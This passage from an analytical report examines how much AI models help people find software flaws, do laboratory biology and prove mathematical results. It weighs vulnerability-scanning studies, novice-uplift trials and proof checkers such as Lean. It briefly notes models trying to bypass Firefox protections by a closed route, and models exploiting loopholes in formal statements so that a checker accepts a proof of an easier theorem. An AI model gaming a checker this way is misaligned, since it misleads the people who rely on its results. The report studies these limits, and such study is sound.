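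Of the 271 Firefox bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla usually rates a bug as high because of the kind of error the test produces, assuming that someone might be able to exploit such an error with enough effort. It rarely builds an exploit to check, since a failed attempt would prove little and the time is better spent on repairs, so a high rating doesn't mean that the bug can be used in an attack. In most cases an attacker would need several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla's logs also recorded many attempts by the models to get past those layers by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

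That policy makes sense for a defender, who can fix a bug without knowing whether it is exploitable. But an attacker needs to know, and the exploit tests suggest that this was still by far the harder step for most models in mid-2026.

### Can small models find the same flaws?

Another dispute is over whether search needs a leading model. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he showed eight inexpensive models the relevant code for flaws Anthropic had publicised in April. All eight recognised one of the flaws, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens, but only one fully worked out a second, subtler flaw. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security comes from the system built around a model, including its methods for choosing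 where to look and checking the results, rather than from the model itself.

Critics replied that Fort had removed the search. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding a needle in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that a real search starts with a full body of code and no hints, so the results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve unaided.

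Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection. Semgrep also sells tools for finding flaws in code. It gave five models, including three leading commercial ones, the whole files containing the same two flaws, and allowed each model eight attempts per flaw. None fully identified either flaw, though a few attempts came close. When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, a short section of the file, all three commercial models recognised one of the flaws on every attempt. Even a whole file is a small amount of code to search, since an operating system has tens of thousands of files.

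False alarms were the other problem. After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported it in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, where it no longer existed.

A model with those error rates would be almost useless for searching. If it checked 1,000 functions and one was flawed, it would flag that one and about 666 sound ones. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but the rate would have to be far lower before a person could read all the reports. Deciding whether a selected piece of code is flawed is closer to verification than to search, and most of the small models did it badly.

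Fort responded in *System Over Model* with a real search. AISLE built a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine each file separately and then recheck its own findings over several rounds. On the flaw that all eight models had recognised, the added checking reduced both false alarms and correct detections. Among the three models that took part in both tests, false alarms on the repaired code fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, and detections of the original flaw fell from nine in nine to six in nine. The second test was also harder because it used a whole file, and it counted only false alarms about that flaw.

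AISLE then scanned the core of the FreeBSD operating system, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed. All of AISLE's scanning and testing for the study cost less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time. So cheap models can find some unknown bugs in a large program without being told where to look. But nobody reviewed the other findings, so the overall rate of false alarms is unknown. The number of flaws the scanner missed is also unknown.

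An independent researcher who writes as clearbluejar repeated the test on a smaller scale, with about 50 files and two models that anyone can download. The results included the known flaw and 30 false positives. A further automatic check cut the false positives to five and kept the real flaw, which raised the share of real findings from about 3% to 17%. The results support both Fort's argument that the surrounding system matters a great deal and the critics' argument that small models leave much more sorting to do.

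*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to attack their systems), finds that people often cited AISLE's first study as showing more than it did. The essay notes that AISLE has a commercial interest and that Schneier, who cited the study, apparently advises the company. It also points out that AISLE asked models to describe exploits but never to build working ones. Fort accepted that building exploits may still depend on the most capable models, but considered it less relevant to defenders.

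### Two exploited vulnerabilities out of 300

Attackers had exploited two (0.67%) of 300 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Project Glasswing, according to a count that Garrity published in late September and that The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Garrity's list classed 180 of the 300 as high or critical in severity. The count gives some evidence of how quickly attackers use the flaws that AI finds.

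The 300 are only a small part of what the models found. Anthropic says its Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Companies often fix flaws in their own products without publishing each one. Mozilla, for example, used three public identifiers to cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, so a count of published vulnerabilities can't be compared directly with a count of bugs.

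The two exploited flaws are some evidence about whether reporting flaws in this way helps attackers. Models can now turn a recent patch into an exploit within hours, so attackers could in principle have used many of the 300 against people who were slow to update. They rarely did, as far as anyone had noticed by September, but many of the flaws had been public for only a few months, and some attacks go undetected.

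The count is much weaker evidence about how attackers use models. All 300 flaws are on the list because someone reported them to defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw with a model has a strong reason to keep it secret, and if defenders discover it later, they won't credit it to Anthropic. If attackers had used models to find and exploit fifty other flaws, the count would still be two out of 300. To measure that use, researchers would have to start from known attacks and determine whether a model had helped to find or exploit each flaw involved.

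## Whether skill on written biology tasks carries over to the laboratory

Unlike a suspected software flaw, a biological idea usually has to be tested with a physical experiment, which can take days or weeks, uses up materials and requires practical skill. A model that proposes a thousand candidates is therefore much less useful to a biologist who has time to test only ten.

Models already do well on written questions about laboratory work. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that year that models had overtaken PhD-level biologists at troubleshooting. But in OpenAI's tests, one of its 2026 models scored 44% on questions about laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54%. How much such scores matter for risk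 depends on whether people can turn the answers into working experiments. Trials on computers and trials in laboratories have so far given quite different results.

### A physical experiment as a checker

The result of an experiment depends on who carries it out, whereas a proof checker returns the same result whoever runs it. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being sound, an unsound plan always fails, and a novice can carry out a sound plan correctly one time in ten. After the novice fails once, the chance that the plan is sound is still 47%, because the novice would probably have failed anyway. After one failure by an expert who carries out sound plans correctly nine times in ten, the chance would be 9%. A success by either would show that the plan is sound, but the novice has only a 5% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, compared with 45% for the expert.

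Hands-on skill is therefore part of both verification in biology and the practical work that comes later. A lack of skill also weakens the loop of proposing, checking and revising, because it is hard to determine from a novice's report of a failure whether the model should change the plan or suggest another attempt at the same one.

Even a well-run experiment can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas the evidence in an ordinary laboratory is often ambiguous or contradictory.

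Choosing which test to run next matters more when each test is expensive. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on this skill using 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The agents saw the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's decision, and had to propose the next step. Biologists checked every task, and each answer was scored against 20 to 22 criteria based on the real decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

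The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, which suggests that an expert who could supply the hint would get much more from them than a novice would. But the score measures agreement with one laboratory's decision, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. Each agent attempted each task only once.

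OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine procedure, analysed the results and tried again. Over several rounds, the procedure became 79 times more efficient. This is good evidence that a model can make good use of repeated experiments in a working laboratory, but not that the same process would work for someone without a laboratory or the skill to use one. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

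Computational design has the same limit, because nobody knows whether a design works until someone tests it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, an early step in developing drugs, and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At 10%, a laboratory would have to test 29 independent designs for a 95% chance of at least one success, but at 35% only seven. Better search can therefore save a lot of laboratory work, although most of the designs still failed. Specialised design tools have usually required expertise to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for RAND, found that AI agents could manage the first steps of using such tools, which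 could lower that barrier, and recommended targeted tests of what agents can design.

### Large gains on computer tasks

The strongest evidence that models help novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming, with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models from the first half of 2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

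Ten of the participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written tests over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being equally able. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, either with or without models.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points, or a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 17% means odds of about 1 to 5. The gain is still large, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, leaves little doubt that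 the models helped.

Four of the tests also had scores from experts who worked without models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On one set of practical virology questions, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The study also didn't test whether novices would match experts who used the same models.

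Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. So the novices' judgement often made the answers worse, and much of the measured uplift may have come from copying what a model had written. Copying is enough to answer a written test, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the instructions.

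The novices were also poor at recognising wrong answers. About 83% of those with models tried to verify the models' output, yet when they reported being 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models. In an experiment, a confident mistake can waste days of work before anyone discovers it.

Models didn't help on one set of tasks. Both groups received a key published paper at the start, and the group with models scored 53%, compared with 58% for the group without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If they are right, a good part of the uplift on the other tasks came from help with search. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks and the models refused some requests.

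### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

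The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that represented the kind of work involved in producing a virus. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which group they were in, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

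The researchers registered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

Other measures were more favourable. On one of the core tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the people with models finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but the researchers made many such comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

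Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps are not independent evidence, because someone who gets a long way through a task counts as a success at every step along the way. A few capable people could therefore tip most of the comparisons. When the researchers combined the results in a statistical model that allowed for this overlap, they estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* accordingly describes the result as a positive trend with no significant advantage on the most demanding measure.

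The people with models averaged 23 prompts a day, but their opinion of the models' help fell between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the one task with enough successes to test this.

The result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast 8% and 16%. If virologists overestimate what novices can do unaided, their estimates of what novices can do with a model also deserve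 some caution. But the virologists were few, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

### What so few completions can exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial left a wide range of possible effects. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better.

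That range excludes the forecasters' median prediction of a 15-point gain, at least for these models, people and tasks. But it includes a gain of 5 points, which could matter a great deal if many people might attempt something dangerous. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of people, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

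The researchers had planned for many more successes. They chose the number of participants assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. They would have needed about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten novices from the laboratory's staff attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of those with o1 and one of those without it completed the procedure on their first attempt. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time.

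| Trial | Novices | Measure | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks | 57 | Right answers | about 5% | over 17% |
| Active Site | 153 | Completed all core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Los Alamos | 10 | Completed procedure at first attempt | 20% | 60% |

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their procedure was too easy because people without a model could mostly complete it, although staff had helped anyone who got stuck. A trial can't detect much uplift if nearly everyone succeeds unaided, or if nearly everyone in both groups fails, as at Active Site. Finding a task of the right difficulty could take a long series of pilots. The Los Alamos researchers therefore recommend giving up on statistical significance and recording in detail how people use the model and where it helps. Such records would help explain how uplift happens, but estimating its size would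 still require a large enough comparison.

The first two trials in the table used models of much the same generation, which makes comparing them more informative. On computer tasks, models raised the share of correct answers by a factor of about 3.4. In the laboratory, even the top of the interval for a typical task was a factor of only 2.62. The tasks and participants were too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that the gain on written work only partly carried over to the laboratory.

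The Active Site trial had both of the limits that Ho and Berg warned about, since it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, but only 156 hours. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, so completing the core tasks doesn't show that someone could do the whole job alone. METR adds that users and the tools built around a model may improve for months after its release. It also says it is unknown whether trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

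### Poor hands or poor advice

Some people thought the Active Site result confirmed that tacit knowledge keeps novices from doing complex biology. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. This reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

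This distinction affects how to interpret the failures. In an invented example, 50 novices reach a practical stage and 10 succeed, which suggests a 20% success rate at the practical work. If 25 of the 50 had followed advice that could never have worked, the success rate among the other 25 was 40%. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many of the misdirected participants would have succeeded with better advice. Some would surely have made other mistakes.

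They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential errors and handled badly written questions much better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift. But their evidence is about the quality of advice, and a person can still fail after receiving good advice. The reanalysis weakens the case that tacit knowledge explains the null result, though it doesn't show how much a lack of tacit knowledge would hinder someone using a newer model.

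The trial's models are now old. METR counted four new leading models released during the trial, and the last one participants received arrived only in the final week. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Claude Opus 4, which was available from the trial's first day, was about a year and a half old when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared in November.

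No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models yet. METR, which had a researcher helping to run the first trial, says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such studies. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any one model, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. This would work only for models whose developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which excludes models that anyone can download.

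A repeat would also test the forecasts. After learning the results, the people Parry and colleagues surveyed expected about 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis.

Parry and colleagues also asked how much the laboratory results should change estimates of real danger. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined by at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median forecast was 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only roughly double the risk. That makes sense, because the definition of an outbreak included accidents and a laboratory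 trial covers only part of what a deliberate attack would require.

### Trials with experts

These trials all studied novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, and that specialists working in their own field would gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of having a model, but it was a poor test of this because 84% of its participants scored in the bottom third of a scale of biological experience.

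Written trials give some support to the view that experts gain more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 experts and 50 students answered questions about creating biological threats, half of each group with the model. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In April 2026, Anthropic reported trials of Claude Mythos Preview in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a laboratory procedure and for a catastrophic scenario. Among 33 participants, those with a model earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%. None of the plans was fully workable.

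A gain on written tasks is better evidence of real uplift for an expert than for a novice. Suppose a model raises the chance of producing a sound plan by 20 percentage points for both. An expert who can carry out a sound plan 60% of the time then gains 12 points in overall chance of success, while a novice who can do so 1% of the time gains 0.2 points. The null result at Active Site therefore offers little reassurance about people who already have laboratory skills.

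Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safeguards, rely largely on experts' ratings. For Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists worked through scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Biologists who had also tested the previous model rated the new one no higher. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for insights that few people in the world could provide.

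Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts described in the company's threshold for novel weapons, partly because the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. Such repetition makes a model less useful for search, because versions of one idea are likely to fail together.

In tests, the next model, Mythos 5.2, saved teams a lot of time, but their plans scored low for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card on an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to develop a plan for one of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without Mythos 5.2. Yet no plan had ever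 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

These figures are opinions and estimates rather than comparisons with a group that had no model. People who have just spent two days using a tool may misjudge how well they would have done without it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the threshold, but doubted that this kind of exercise would give warning before a later model crossed it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, asked Anthropic to run larger tests with people and commission independent assessments.

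No published trial seems to measure how much a model helps experts in a laboratory. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder to run than trials with novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. Success is also harder to define. Active Site's staff could compare each result with a known standard, but a trial of novel work would need a way to judge something nobody had made before.

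## What mathematics shows about search with and without an automatic checker

Mathematicians can reliably judge novel work because a computer can check a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. They also give models many problems that have no automatic check, which makes it possible to compare how much search helps with and without a checker. Differences in laboratory skill or equipment don't complicate the comparison.

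The results come from models working mostly alone, but the history of an open problem gives a rough baseline for uplift. If specialists have failed to prove a conjecture for sixty years, a correct proof from a model gives them something they couldn't get with the tools they had. The baseline means much less for problems that few people tried. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some were minor and solvable with known methods, and one had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Skilled attention is scarce in mathematics, as the Ptaceks said it is for obscure software.

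### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and symbols, and leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that each one is so basic that a computer can verify it mechanically. Lean is the most popular language for writing formal proofs among mathematicians, as Taylor notes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). Taylor uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics.

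Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a proof comes from a professor, a model or faulty software, so a user doesn't need to trust whoever or whatever did the search.

Human checking is much slower and less reliable than automatic checking. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed the result only in November 2026. That month, the start-up Axiom Math also announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof took tens of thousands of pages. In the process, the company found 96 minor errors in 47 published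 papers.

Until recently, few people used proof checkers for new research because translating a proof into formal language took so much expert labour. That changed in the summer of 2026. In September, a team of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine points out that automatic translation lets models check their own work, so they can propose, check and revise in a loop.

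A proof checker can need a lot of computing power, and it can have bugs. The Fermat proof runs to 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an ordinary computer ran out of memory trying to check it, and Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel is also a program, and it has had at least one bug that threatened its reliability. Lean is therefore not quite an exact checker, but it is far closer to one than a human reader is.

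### What a person still has to check

A person still has to check that a formal statement means what its author intended, because Lean can't. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that for any exponent of three or more, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The two-line version is about natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but would reject any attempted proof.

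A formal statement that is accidentally false does little harm, because nobody can prove it. One that is accidentally too easy is more of a problem, because the checker will accept a proof of it. The risk grows with the amount of searching. If the statement has a loophole, a model that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted is quite likely to find the loophole before it finds a proof of the real theorem.

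Some formal statements take far more work to read than others. One theorem in OpenAI's October release is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines, because Mathlib does not yet have the necessary definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

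According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the theorem is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against most slips, since a wrong definition would usually make such a precise theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier. Even so, reading 5,600 lines is far less work than checking tens of thousands of pages.

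### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so it published solutions or progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

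Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of its most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the real cost was nearly eleven times higher, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. That is still cheap for problems of this difficulty. A success rate of 9% is acceptable when each failure costs a few hundred dollars and harms nobody, though it would be a poor return on a mathematician's career.

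Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results came with formal proofs, while Xena gives a figure of 45% of the papers, counting any paper with Lean code. The presence of Lean code does not mean that the main theorem was checked. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38, or roughly one in eight, had code that did not even state the main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code establishes only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said otherwise.

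In August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. By October it had far more proofs than formal checks, and it said it would add more formalisations as it obtained them. So a large enough supply of candidate proofs can create a backlog even in the field with the best checker. Reading the formal statements to confirm that they match the original problems takes even longer. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this. In November, Xena said that people had still not done the necessary tests for many of the papers, though its author saw no reason to expect any to fail.

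OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that such errors occur only in unchecked proofs, because all three withdrawals came from one error and about 55% of the papers had no code. A stronger reason to expect this is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

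The three withdrawals out of 722 also reflect only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate. Careful readers need weeks or months to check a long paper. By 10 October, another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

Errors matter more when papers build on each other, as the three withdrawn ones did. The release also includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release. If three such papers each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%. With ten papers, it would be 60%. If the proofs are formal, a later one can use an earlier one without adding doubt, provided that both theorems are stated correctly.

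It is hard to say how much of the success was due to search alone. Only ten of the results came with the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts. Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders couldn't tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go before Lean checked it, or revised it over repeated rounds of feedback from Lean. The results show what a model can find by itself only if Lean came in at the end. If the model used Lean's feedback throughout, they show what it can find with constant help from an exact checker, and are much weaker evidence about fields that have no such checker.

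### The Erdős study

In a Google DeepMind study from January 2026, people had to do the final checking for the same kind of search. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database of Erdős problems to Aletheia, an AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Aletheia's own checks reduced the number of candidates, and human experts then judged those that remained. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* gives the counts.

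| Stage | Number | Share of graded solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Solutions the system proposed | 212 | – |
| Solutions experts could grade | 200 | 100% |
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 | 6.5% |

All 137 wrong solutions had passed the system's own checks. At least in January, then, this model's reading of its own proofs in ordinary language was a poor substitute for a proof checker. The experts had to grade about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended question.

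The other 50 failures were correct solutions to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. Lean would not necessarily have caught them. If someone had formalised each problem as the system understood it, Lean would have rejected the 137 wrong solutions and accepted all 63 correct ones, of which only 21% answered the intended question. If an expert had written the formal statements beforehand, Lean could have excluded the 50 as well. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark this way, with 68 Erdős conjectures already stated in Lean, so a model can't choose an easier reading.

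Proof checkers also cannot test whether a result is new. Feng and colleagues count 13 problems they resolved, eight by finding existing solutions in the literature and five with seemingly new solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, written in November, credits the study with four such solutions. On either count, at most one graded solution in forty was both new and an answer to the intended question.

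The January and October results are not directly comparable, so they don't show that models improved from 6.5% to almost 100%. The Erdős figures cover every solution that the experts could grade. OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish, after whatever checks it made, and nobody has graded them all in the same way.

Experts were also slow to reach a verdict in another exercise early in the year. OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions written by leading specialists. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had been confident about another that turned out to be wrong, and several were still under review. Since the experts had not settled all ten proofs, they would be far from able to review hundreds in a few weeks.

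### Factoring, where one multiplication is enough

Some mathematical answers can be checked without experts or a formal language. The RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how hard it is to break a common kind of encryption. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes two records set in September 2026. The old record, for a number of 829 bits (250 digits), had stood since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with help from its agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude.

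One multiplication checks the answer, so nobody has to trust either company, read the agents' code or decide what the problem was supposed to mean. A correct product would confirm the answer even if the code was full of errors.

The records don't measure uplift, because both men had expertise and a great deal of computing power, and nobody ran the same projects without AI agents. The old record may have lasted six years partly because few people were trying to beat it. Two records in 16 days after such a long gap do suggest that the agents saved a lot of skilled labour, but measuring how much would require a trial.

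Factoring is also an exception to the rule that mathematical results give nobody a means of harm. Challenge numbers protect no messages, but numbers of the same kind do, and an attacker who factors one of those can read the messages it protects. Finding the answer, checking it and obtaining the weapon are then almost a single step. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys, which are longer than any of the numbers factored so far, are now vulnerable to many organisations with large data centres.

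### Judgement without a checker

Researchers often have to judge which of two ideas is better, and no program can settle that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the proposal that experts preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Sixty percent of 92 is about 55 pairs, only nine more than the average from guessing. Someone who guessed every time would do at least that well about 4% of the time. If ten models all guessed, at least one would reach that score about a third of the time, so the best score from a group of models is weak evidence of any skill. If people match the experts' choices only 77% of the time, those choices are partly a matter of opinion, and a model could lose marks for a defensible answer.

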